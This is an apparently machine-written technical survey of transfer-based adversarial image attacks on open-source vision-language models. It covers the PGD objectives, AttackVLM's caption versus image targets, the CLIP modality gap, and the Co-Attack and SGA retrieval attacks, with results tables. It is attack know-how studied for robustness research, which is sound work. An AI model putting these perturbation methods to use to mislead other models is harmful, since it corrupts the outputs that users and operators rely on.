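# Transfer-based adversarial attacks on open-source vision-language models and the effect of chained multimodal steps

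## How transfer attacks on vision-language models work

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with some text, and responds in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about a chart. An adversarial attack on a VLM changes the image too slightly for most people to notice, to make the answer wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on one model whose weights are public (the surrogate), then gives the changed image to the different model they want to mislead (the victim), without ever using the victim's answers to adjust it.

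Adversarial images are older than VLMs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) studied them in image classifiers. It tried to explain why an image built against one classifier often fools another with a different architecture or different training images, and why the two often agree on the wrong label. VLMs have the same weakness because of the component that processes images. They also let the attacker use text, and some attacks use a caption of what the victim model should report. Others work in chained steps, where each step uses a caption, a reworded text or a coarser target from the step before. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of this makes an attack transfer better than plain repetition.

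### Encoder, connector, language model

In most open-source VLMs, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the format of a language model's word vectors, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple example. Its encoder g turns an image X into features Z = g(X), with roughly one vector for each small patch of the picture. Its connector is a single matrix W, which produces vectors H = W·Z of the same dimension as the word vectors of Vicuna, the language model. Vicuna then processes H alongside the words of the question.

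Connectors differ between models. InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, which *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes as a set of learned query vectors that attend to the image features. Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one vector. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

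In all these designs, the language model never receives pixels directly, so the encoder determines what visual information it can use. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to explain why the choice of encoder matters so much for ordinary performance. It matters for attacks in the same way. If the encoder's output for a photograph of a cat resembles its usual output for a sports car, the only other evidence the language model has is the question.

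That encoder is very often CLIP or a relative of CLIP. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) finds that most approaches adopt CLIP-based encoders. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP as a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Training pushes an image's embedding (the vector the encoder produces for it) towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and text end up in one space, where an inner product measures how well they match. Because the image encoder's output is already aligned with language, a VLM developer can use a light connector to link it to the language model.

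In LLaVA the match is exact. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then W together with the language model, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. Anyone who downloads the same CLIP model therefore holds LLaVA's encoder, weight for weight. Elsewhere there is only a family resemblance:

- BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use EVA-CLIP, a separately trained variant.
- SigLIP keeps CLIP's design but, as *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, replaces the softmax in its training loss with a sigmoid. Gemma 3 has an encoder of this type, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), while InternVL3.5 has its own, InternViT.
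- OpenCLIP, an open replication, is close to the original partly through its data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP models filtered the two billion pairs of the LAION-2B training set.

Developers of newer models also retrain the encoder. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder was first trained with a CLIP-style objective and then jointly with the rest of the model. Qwen3-VL starts from public SigLIP-2 weights and updates them over roughly two trillion tokens of joint training. Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, though *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that it still has a vision encoder. For these models, a public encoder is at best an earlier version of the one the model uses. Most published attacks are tested on easier models in this respect. *VIP* (2025), a paper on attacks as a form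 of privacy protection, observes that the usual victims are still LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) defines a threat model by the attacker's knowledge, goal and capabilities. Its attack, AttackVLM, is the usual baseline for later attacks.

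Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim model. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute gradients through them. A query-based attacker can only send images and read the answers. Zhao and colleagues' query method makes 100 small random changes to an image, measures how each one affects the similarity between the answer and the target text, and estimates a gradient from those differences. A transfer attacker has neither the victim's weights nor its answers to work from. Papers often call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box", so readers can't tell from the label alone which kind a success rate refers to. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), adds a grey-box category for attackers who have one component, such as the vision encoder. A transfer attack on LLaVA that uses LLaVA's own CLIP encoder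 fits this category better than "black-box".

Any attacker could run a white-box attack on an open-source model. Researchers treat these models as closed so that they can study attacks with limited access on systems that other groups can also test.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x to change the answer of a victim model F. The attack is either untargeted or targeted, and a loss L measures how far an answer is from a reference. An untargeted attacker maximises L(F(x + δ), true answer) and accepts any error. A targeted attacker minimises L(F(x + δ), chosen answer), where the chosen answer might be a caption about a sports car for a picture of a cat. When the output is free text, deciding whether an answer is wrong or matches the target requires a scoring rule, and these rules differ between papers.

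The perturbation budget ε is the most that an attacker may change any single pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, the setting in AttackVLM, a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of at most about 3 percent of the full range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the budget as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and leave better notions of similarity to future work. Two perturbations with the same ε can differ in visibility.

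### The objective and the update

The transfer attacker cannot compute F, so a surrogate encoder takes its place. Let f be the surrogate's image encoder and t a target embedding, with both vectors scaled to length 1. The attacker solves

maximise  S(δ) = f(x + δ) · t,  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

S is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The target t may come from a caption or from a picture of the wanted scene. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead push the embedding away from that of the original image. The formula doesn't include the victim's language model or the user's question, so the attack relies on the change in the embedding also changing the answer.

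The standard solver is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, adapted to this objective, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇S(xₖ)) ).

The gradient ∇S gives, for each pixel value, how fast the similarity rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. The step size α sets how far each value moves, and Π clips any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The procedure climbs here; the word "descent" comes from minimising the negative of the objective.)

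This example uses three pixel values, all at 100, with gradient (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), step size 1 and budget 8. For simplicity, the gradient stays the same at every step. By a linear estimate, one step raises S by 0.4 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

| After step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 99 | 101 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 102 | 98 | 102 | 1.4 |
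| 8 | 108 | 92 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 108 (clipped from 109) | 92 (clipped from 91) | 108 (clipped from 109) | 5.6 |

These gradients are far larger than real ones, so the gain exceeds the range of a cosine. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a quarter as large. This is the right choice under a per-pixel budget, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move. If the attacker scaled each change to its gradient, the changes would be (8, −2, 4) when the first pixel hit the limit, and the gain would be only 4.2.

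A real encoder is not linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes, and PGD recomputes it at every step (100 times in AttackVLM). To test how much the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on small image classifiers from 100,000 random starts around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other method using only gradients would do much better. If the same holds for CLIP encoders, most transfer attacks already solve their surrogate problem about as well as any gradient-based method can, and their results differ because they choose different problems to solve.

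### Why tiny changes add up

Three pixels are a poor guide to a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common encoder input, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the attacker may move all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the consequence for a linear model. If the weights have average magnitude m and there are n of them, a sign-aligned perturbation raises the output by ε·m·n. The limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total effect grows with n. (In the example above, m is 0.7/3, and 8 × 0.7/3 × 3 again gives 5.6.)

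Suppose the average gradient is one millionth per unit of pixel value. The linear gain across the whole image is then 8 × 0.000001 × 150,528, or about 1.2. That is more than the difference in cosine similarity between unrelated embeddings, at 0, and identical ones, at 1. The true gain has to be smaller, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1 and the linear estimate becomes inaccurate as it approaches that limit, but a budget of 8 still leaves a lot of room to change the embedding.

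Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient entry had a magnitude of 0.000001, random signs would typically shift S by 8 × 0.000001 × √150,528, or about 0.003. The aligned perturbation shifts S about 388 times as much.

### Why a perturbation can transfer

An attack can transfer even when the victim's gradient differs from the surrogate's. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial images fill broad regions instead of isolated points, and a perturbation works on a second model if it is large enough and has a positive inner product with that model's gradient. If the victim's gradient for the three pixels is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), the perturbation (8, −8, 8) from the table gains 2.4 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 3.2 on the victim, even though the third pixel moves the wrong way. Across 150,528 values of equal weight,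 the perturbation would keep a tenth of the surrogate's gain if the two gradients agreed in sign on 55 percent of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained models make the same mistakes because networks trained on one task come to resemble the same linear classifier. They attacked one network on handwritten digits and looked at the images that both it and a second model got wrong. On those images, a simple linear model chose the same wrong digit as the network 84.6 percent of the time, and a strongly non-linear model did so 54.3 percent of the time. Linearity seems to explain a good part of the agreement, though the researchers say it does not explain all of it.

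In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features" in the data, which are faint patterns that predict an image's label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. To show that these patterns carry real information, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it a wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. When the wrong classes were random, a new classifier trained only on this dataset still correctly classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test images on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark. When the classes were swapped by a fixed rule, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, the figure was 43.7 percent.

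Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a dataset of the second type, built from attacks on a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from it, the more often attacks on ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary models of that architecture. This is fairly direct evidence that attacks transfer because models use the same features. That explanation does not cover every adversarial image. The paper cites work by Nakkiran, who deliberately built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier could learn nothing useful from them.

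These experiments used classifiers, so extending their results to VLMs is an inference, though a natural one. Encoders trained to match web images to captions with nearly the same objective, and sometimes on data that one of them filtered, probably rely on many of the same faint patterns.

### Why it can fail

PGD uses whatever raises S on the surrogate, whether it is a pattern that many models share or a quirk of that one model. The perturbation overfits to the surrogate much as a model overfits to its training set. If the victim's gradient in the toy example were (0.3, 0.2, −0.1), the same perturbation would still raise S by 5.6 on the surrogate, but by 2.4 − 1.6 − 0.8 = 0 on the victim. A high similarity on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the attack will work on other models. Zhao and colleagues suspected overfitting when, of their two objectives, the one with the higher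 surrogate score had less effect on the victims.

A common remedy is to attack a surrogate ensemble, maximising the average similarity over several surrogates. Averaging the gradients (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.1) gives (0.35, 0.05, 0.05), so the attacker raises all three pixels by 8. The first model's gain falls from 5.6 to 4.0, and the second's rises from 0 to 3.2. Whether the attack transfers to a third model depends on how much that model has in common with both. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) varied the ensemble from one to seven image classifiers and found no clear effect of its size on transfer, but the classifiers differed only in random seed, so the ensemble added little variety.

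Gupta and colleagues also describe a transfer failure that can occur without model-specific quirks. Two networks can compute the same function even if the second stores its internal vectors in rotated coordinates. A change to the input affects both equally, but a change designed for the first network's internal vector generally points in a useless direction when added to the second's. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect that carries over averages zero, with a typical size of √(2/(πH)) of the original, or about 1.2 percent at H = 4,096.

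They argue that images act on a VLM's language model more like internal changes than like input, because each connector places image features in its own coordinates. In their tests, image attacks meant to unlock harmful answers transferred only between VLMs whose features after the connector had similar geometry. Attacking the encoder's embedding partly avoids this problem. If the victim uses the same encoder, the altered image produces the same features, and the victim's own connector maps them into its language model's coordinates. If the victim uses a different encoder, matching features are not guaranteed, and the attack depends entirely on features the two encoders share.

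### Iteration and chaining

PGD repeats one fixed objective over many steps. The gradient changes because the image changes, while f and t stay fixed. In a chained attack, the objective or inputs at one step depend on a text, caption or target produced at an earlier step. Plain PGD has tₖ = t for every step k, whereas a chained attack may compute tₖ from the output of step k − 1. An attack that compares a new random crop of the image at each step is not chained in this sense, because the choice of crop does not depend on the previous result.

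The published chains are of three kinds:

- **Across modalities.** The attacker alters the text, uses the altered text to guide the change to the image, and in some versions goes back to the text again. Co-Attack and Set-level Guidance belong here.
- **Across captions.** A captioning model describes the half-finished adversarial image, and the new caption enters the next step's objective. Chain of Attack works this way. Jain and colleagues describe it as updating the image through semantic correlations between modalities.
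- **Across target resolutions.** The attacker first matches a coarse version of the target and then finer ones, as in PRAF-Attack.

Chaining may help transfer because a changing objective gives PGD less opportunity to fit the quirks of a single embedding, and a caption may keep the perturbation tied to content that other models also represent. It could also hurt transfer, since a poor caption misdirects every later step and the captioning model is another surrogate that the attack can overfit. Chained attacks also tend to use more models and computation, so a higher success rate is evidence for chaining itself only if the unchained attack had the same surrogates, budget, number of gradient steps and scoring rule.

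## AttackVLM and the choice between a target caption and a target image

AttackVLM is plain PGD with a fixed target embedding t. Zhao and colleagues ran two versions that differ only in t, which gives a simple test of whether text helps an attack transfer. One version embeds the caption that the victim should produce, and the other embeds a picture of the scene in that caption. The caption version scored far higher on the surrogate, but the picture version changed the victims' answers more.

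### Two targets from one caption

Let f be the surrogate's image encoder, e its text encoder and c the target caption. Zhao and colleagues call the caption version MF-it, for matching image features to text features:

maximise  f(x + δ) · e(c),  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

This is the obvious choice, since CLIP's training pulls images towards their captions in the same way. Zhao and colleagues doubted it because earlier research suggested that models like CLIP treat a caption as a bag of words, so that "a black dog on a white sofa" and "a white dog on a black sofa" match a photograph about equally well. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later showed that each encoder does record which colour belongs to which object, and that the problem arises in comparing an image embedding with a text embedding.

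The picture version, MF-ii, avoids that comparison. A public text-to-image model G (Stable Diffusion) draws the caption, and the attacker matches the drawing:

maximise  f(x + δ) · f(G(c)),  subject to the same budget.

G runs once, before PGD starts, so each step takes as much computation as in MF-it. But G can draw the caption incorrectly. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a later attack that also uses generated pictures, gives the example of a caption about two giraffes with a man and a woman. Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man, and the victim's answer mentioned giraffes but not both people. Apart from such errors, the choice of generator seems to matter little, since Zhao and colleagues found that using real photographs from the captioned dataset as targets worked about as well.

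### The reversal

The clean images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by object class. Zhao and colleagues paired each one with a random caption from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with human-written descriptions, so the target was usually unrelated to the image. Both versions used ε = 8 and 100 PGD steps.

The surrogate score is the similarity between the altered image and the target caption. With CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, MF-it reached 0.570 and MF-ii 0.302. The victim score is the similarity between the victim's answer and the target caption, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. The two scores are on different scales. Unrelated captions score about 0.4 on the second, so each victim result needs to be compared with the score for the clean image.

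| Victim | Clean image | MF-it | MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

On MiniGPT-4, MF-ii gained 0.105 over the clean image, about four times as much as MF-it. On UniDiffuser, a diffusion model that generates both images and text, both versions worked well, with MF-ii modestly ahead. Neither had much effect on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues also tested BLIP and BLIP-2, but the MF-it results reported for the two are identical to the last digit. Separate runs on two models are very unlikely to match that closely, so it is safer to leave both models out of the comparison.

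All of these victims are old models, and their scores are of historical interest only, but the ordering of the two objectives has held up fairly well. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated both with the same budget and number of steps on six open VLMs, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer matched the target. MF-ii scored higher on all six, with 72.1 percent to 48.2 on UniDiffuser, 81.0 to 72.0 on MiniGPT-4 and 61.0 to 27.6 on LLaVA. Both were weak on LLaVA-NeXT, the largest victim at 72 billion parameters, at 15.6 and 4.1 percent.

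LLaVA's 61.0 percent seems inconsistent with the near-zero effect that Zhao and colleagues measured. The choice of surrogate may explain the difference, because LLaVA uses a larger CLIP model than ViT-B/32, but Wang, Luo and colleagues do not say which surrogate they used for each victim.

### MF-tt and the victim's answers

Zhao and colleagues have a third objective, MF-tt, which compares text with text. If F(x + δ) is the victim's answer, the attacker solves

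maximise  e(F(x + δ)) · e(c),  subject to the same budget.

AttackVLM's query-based method estimates the missing gradient of F from the victim's answers. In the main experiments, this search starts from the finished MF-ii image. On LLaVA, the combination scored 0.542, compared with 0.400 for MF-ii alone, so the model was vulnerable at ε = 8 even though the transferred image had hardly affected it.

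MF-ii followed by MF-tt is not a pure transfer attack, because the final image depends on the victim model's responses to earlier ones. An operator could notice or limit the many requests that MF-tt needs. MF-tt also optimises almost the same quantity as the CLIP score used to evaluate it. A success rate for "AttackVLM" in a later paper may refer to any of the three objectives, so readers need to check which.

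MF-tt depends heavily on its starting point. When Wang, Ma and colleagues ran it on its own against BLIP-2, the CLIP score was 0.306, compared with 0.303 for clean images. The gain was probably small because small random changes to a clean photograph rarely alter the answer in a useful direction, so they provide little information for the estimate.

### Why a higher surrogate score can be worse

Zhao and colleagues suspected that MF-it overfits to the surrogate's cross-modal similarity. This could happen because the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that the victim's encoder does not share, or because it pushes the image's embedding into a region where no real photograph's embedding lies. In the second case, a captioner trained on photographs might misread the embedding even if it used the surrogate's encoder.

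The second possibility is serious because of the modality gap, which means that CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of their shared embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 COCO images and their captions and found two separate clusters. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the clusters were 0.82 apart.

They trace the gap to the start of training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, two networks with different random weights have different cones, and CLIP's training objective keeps the cones apart. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed these starting conditions in a simulation and still found a gap after training, so they attribute the gap to the training objective. An attacker faces the same gap whichever explanation is correct.

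A rough calculation shows how large the effect is. Liang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two CLIP image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings. With thousands of samples, these averages are very nearly the squared lengths of the two cluster centres. If m is the average similarity between an image and an unrelated caption, then

0.82² = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2m,

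which gives m ≈ 0.15. Two unrelated photographs are therefore about three times as similar to each other as a photograph is to an unrelated caption.

The surrogate scores reported by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. Their unaltered ImageNet photographs scored 0.142 against the target captions, and images generated from those captions by Stable Diffusion scored only 0.313. MF-ii's 0.302 is therefore not a weak result, since it is close to the score of images that actually show the target scene. MF-it's 0.570 is well above the score of those images.

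Some of that excess may carry no information about the target. Let g be a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre of the images to the centre of the captions. The similarity then splits into two terms:

f(x + δ) · e(c) = (position of the image along g) × (position of the caption along g) + everything else.

From the figures above, an average image sits at about −0.39 along g and an average caption at about 0.43. Moving the image to the captions' position, with nothing else changed, would raise the similarity by 0.82 × 0.43, or about 0.35, and by roughly that much whatever the caption described. MF-ii cannot gain similarity this way, because its target is an image embedding and is already on the image side. MF-it leads MF-ii by 0.27 on the surrogate, so in principle this movement could account for the whole lead. The estimate is loose, since an embedding of fixed length cannot move along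 g without its other components changing.

### Testing the two explanations

*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) tested the gap explanation directly by attacking ClipCap, a captioner that converts CLIP's single embedding of an image into input for the language model GPT-2. The attacker had the victim's exact encoder, which ruled out encoder mismatch. The budget was ε = 32, four times that of AttackVLM. An attack succeeded if the target class was among the ten, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption. Clean images met this criterion 2.0 percent of the time.

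Real photographs turned out to occupy a very narrow band along g: their positions had a standard deviation of 5.3 percent of the distance between the centres. With a caption as the target and no other constraint, the altered images drifted out of this band towards the text side, and success did not rise steadily with similarity to the target. Sawai and Zhou then subtracted a penalty for movement along g:

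maximise  f(x + δ) · e(c) − λ · f(x + δ) · g.

They set λ so that the altered images had the same average position along g as clean ones, which requires the encoder but not the captioner. The best success rate rose from 44.0 to 57.4 percent. When they reversed the sign and pushed images towards the text side, it fell to 36.0 percent. Replacing g with a random direction gave 37.1 percent, so the benefit comes from the direction of g and not from adding a term. They report only captioning results for the reversed version. In every other version, the attack made a classifier choose the target class almost every time. That makes sense if moving along g raises every caption's similarity together, because a classifier only ranks the captions.

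This is good evidence that the gap can make a caption a poor target. It is less clear whether this happens because captioners fail on embeddings unlike those in their training. If so, a captioner that Sawai and Zhou trained on text embeddings should have done better with altered images on the text side, but it too did better with those on the image side, by 72.0 to 57.4 percent.

There is a similar puzzle with ViECap, the captioner introduced in *Transferable Decoding with Visual Entities for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2023), which also learns from text alone. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) used the two AttackVLM objectives as baselines. On ViECap, MF-it had the higher CLIP score, 77.0 to 75.4 on a scale of 100, but MF-ii scored higher with the paper's GPT-4 judge, 76.6 to 69.3 percent.

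The best evidence for encoder quirks comes from the *InstructTA* experiments. Wang, Ma and colleagues used each victim's vision encoder as the surrogate for both MF-it and MF-ii, again with ε = 8 and 100 steps. If the gap were the main problem, MF-ii should still have outperformed MF-it.

| Victim | CLIP score, MF-it | CLIP score, MF-ii | Successes in 1,000, MF-it | Successes in 1,000, MF-ii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
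| BLIP-2 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 401 | 414 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.665 | 0.654 | 233 | 223 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.606 | 0.615 | 121 | 128 |
| CogVLM | 0.505 | 0.512 | 71 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 18 | 10 |
| Otter | 0.372 | 0.362 | 17 | 18 |

The two are nearly tied throughout. On these victims, a caption target loses most of its disadvantage once the attacker has the right encoder, which we would expect if MF-it had been exploiting quirks of the wrong encoder.

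The two sets of results are probably compatible, because the victim models receive different outputs of the encoder. ClipCap receives the single embedding in which the gap exists. LLaVA and BLIP-2 receive a vector for each image patch, taken before CLIP condenses the image into one embedding, so the position of that embedding along g need not affect them much. This would also help to explain why LLaVA-1.5 and Otter were so hard to steer even with their own encoders, since an attack can move the final embedding without a corresponding change in the patch vectors.

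UniDiffuser is more like ClipCap. *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (2023), which introduced it, says that part of its input is the 512-number embedding from CLIP ViT-B/32. If Zhao and colleagues attacked it with that same encoder, transfer between encoders explains little of either objective's success there, and MF-it's deficit is easier to attribute to the gap. Their use of that encoder is a guess, because they describe their surrogates for this experiment only as models "such as CLIP". On MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA-CLIP, encoder quirks are the more natural explanation for the deficit. "Overfitting" is a fair description of both cases, but a surrogate ensemble, which may help against the quirks of one encoder, would not help with a gap that all the surrogates share.

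### Using a caption alongside an image

A caption can still help when it is not the only target. The full InstructTA attack adds the MF-it objective to one that matches a generated picture. Without MF-it, its success rate on BLIP-2 fell from 51.9 to 47.2 percent. SGHA-Attack also keeps a caption term, along with five generated pictures and terms for the encoder's intermediate layers. It reached 96.4 percent on LLaVA, compared with 61.0 percent for MF-ii alone, but the caption's share of the gain is unknown because the attack makes so many changes at once. In both attacks, the generated pictures give the embedding a realistic target, which may limit the harm the caption term can do.

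MF-it is a weak baseline for attacks that use text in more elaborate ways. An attack that updates a caption at every step could beat MF-it merely because MF-it uses text poorly. To show that the text helps, the attack has to beat MF-ii, which uses text only to generate the target image.

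## Co-Attack and Set-level Guidance, which perturb text and image in turn

Unlike AttackVLM, Co-Attack and Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) change the caption as well as the image. Both are untargeted attacks from research on image-text retrieval. The SGA paper argues that attacks transfer poorly when they ignore the links between image and text. Its experiments partly support this, but most of the success on unfamiliar models comes from the edited captions.

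### Retrieval and its success rule

A retrieval model ranks captions by how well they match an image (text retrieval) or images by how well they match a caption (image retrieval). *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested four such models, mainly on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five human-written captions each. Two are CLIP models, which rank by cosine similarity. CLIP-ViT encodes images with a transformer, and CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, use similarity only to make a shortlist, which a further network then ranks by processing image and caption together. ALBEF and TCL share an architecture and differ in their training objectives, which makes transfer between them comparatively easy.

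Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, give a precise version of the usual definition of attack success rate (ASR). Of the cases where the model ranked a correct match first before the attack, ASR is the share where no correct match ranks first afterwards. A drop to second place behind a near-identical photograph counts as much as a drop to the bottom of the list. In text retrieval, each image has five correct captions, and the attacker has to push all five out of first place. Image retrieval has only one correct picture, which probably explains why ASR is usually higher there.

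Lu and colleagues allowed a perturbation budget of ε = 2, a quarter of AttackVLM's, and one changed word per caption. They chose the word with BERT-Attack, which masks each word in turn to find the most important one, takes candidate replacements from the language model BERT, and keeps the most damaging one.

This attacker is powerful in two ways. Word edits alone raise ASR in text retrieval, which is possible only if the altered captions are in the collection that the model searches, so the attacker must be able to edit that collection. The attacker can also change what a caption means, even with the one-word limit, because a replacement that fits the sentence may have a different meaning. If "horse" replaces "dog", the caption is still fluent but no longer describes the photograph, and a model that ranks it lower has made no mistake.

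### From separate edits to a chain

The simplest way to attack both inputs, which Lu and colleagues call Sep-Attack, is to run PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the caption independently. Co-Attack, which Jiaming Zhang, Yi and Sang introduced in 2022 as a white-box method, alters the caption first, then uses the altered caption to guide the change to the image. It works with a single image-caption pair.

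SGA starts from the observation that image-caption alignment is many-to-many. One photograph might have the captions "a dog runs along the beach" and "a brown animal near the water", and an image embedding that has moved away from the first may still be close to the second. For example, suppose the captions have two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the image starts at (0.90, 0.44). If the attacker moves the image to (0.30, 0.95), its similarity to the first caption falls from 0.90 to 0.30, but its similarity to the second rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

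SGA therefore uses a set of about five captions, c₁ to c_M, and views the image at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original. With f and e again standing for the surrogate's image and text encoders, and all embeddings scaled to length 1, the chain has three steps:

1. For each caption cᵢ, find the one-word edit cᵢ′ that minimises e(cᵢ′) · f(x).
2. Find the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises Σᵢ Σₛ e(cᵢ′) · f(resize(x + δ, s)), where s runs over the five sizes.
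3. Return to the original caption c and find the one-word edit c′ that minimises e(c′) · f(x + δ).

The first step pushes the captions away from the clean image, the second pushes the image away from all the altered captions, and the third edits the caption again based on the altered image. The second step runs ten ordinary PGD iterations with a fixed objective. The steps are chained only in that each uses the previous step's output.

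### Results with ALBEF as the surrogate

Lu and colleagues computed each attack on ALBEF and gave the results to the other models. The table shows ASR in percent.

| Attack | TCL, text retrieval | TCL, image retrieval | CLIP-ViT, text retrieval | CLIP-ViT, image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 3.06 | 6.79 | 8.96 | 13.21 |
| Captions only (BERT-Attack) | 12.64 | 28.07 | 29.33 | 43.17 |
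| Both, separately (Sep-Attack) | 17.60 | 32.95 | 31.17 | 45.23 |
| Co-Attack | 15.21 | 29.49 | 23.60 | 36.48 |
| SGA | 45.42 | 55.25 | 33.38 | 44.16 |

On TCL, SGA's attack success rate (ASR) in text retrieval is about three times that of Co-Attack and two and a half times that of separate text and image edits. This is the main evidence for the claim that cross-modal links help transfer. But Co-Attack also uses such a link, and it did worse than separate edits, which use none. On CLIP-ViT, perturbing only the captions gave an ASR of 43.17 percent in image retrieval, and SGA scored about a point below separate edits.

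In text retrieval, Co-Attack beat separate edits on seven of the twelve surrogate-victim pairs, though never by much more than three points. Its largest losses, of seven to eight points, came when ALBEF was the surrogate and a CLIP model was the victim.

The appendix suggests that the word edits are to blame. On TCL, Co-Attack's altered images alone did slightly better than PGD's (4.64 percent against 3.06), but its altered captions did worse than BERT-Attack's (9.38 percent against 12.64). The gap between the captions was wider on CLIP-ViT (20.98 percent against 29.33). Co-Attack also optimises the output embedding of ALBEF's joint network, while the Sep-Attack in the table optimises the embeddings of the individual encoders. On TCL, the separate word edits scored anywhere from 7.90 to 13.59 percent depending on the embedding. Comparing Co-Attack with Sep-Attack therefore does not isolate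 the effect of the cross-modal link.

A less prominent result supports the link more. Lu and colleagues added momentum, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, to the image half of both attacks. Co-Attack's ASR on TCL rose to 25.40 percent, while that of separate edits fell to 16.02. Random resizing had a similar effect, with 22.23 percent for Co-Attack and 16.75 for separate edits. Perhaps the cross-modal objective helps only once something keeps the perturbation from overfitting. With momentum, however, separate edits scored 23.07 percent on CLIP-ViT, well below the 29.33 for caption edits alone, so these runs probably used weaker word edits.

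### Do the other captions explain the failures?

To explain why Co-Attack transfers badly, Lu and colleagues took the altered images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF and tested them on TCL. There, 50.50 percent of the Co-Attack images matched a caption other than the one the attacker had used, compared with 46.78 percent for separate edits and 28.91 percent for SGA. The differences were smaller on CLIP-ViT, with 40.82 percent for Co-Attack and 34.67 percent for SGA.

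Lu and colleagues describe this as about half of the failures, but by their own definition it is a share of the images that had succeeded on ALBEF. It could also be explained by perturbations that had almost no effect on TCL, since those images would still match all their captions, including the ones the attacker ignored. This seems to have happened often. Of the images that stopped matching the caption used to build the attack on ALBEF, only 40.51 percent also stopped matching it on TCL. SGA raised that share to 54.38 percent, so its images transferred better against that caption too.

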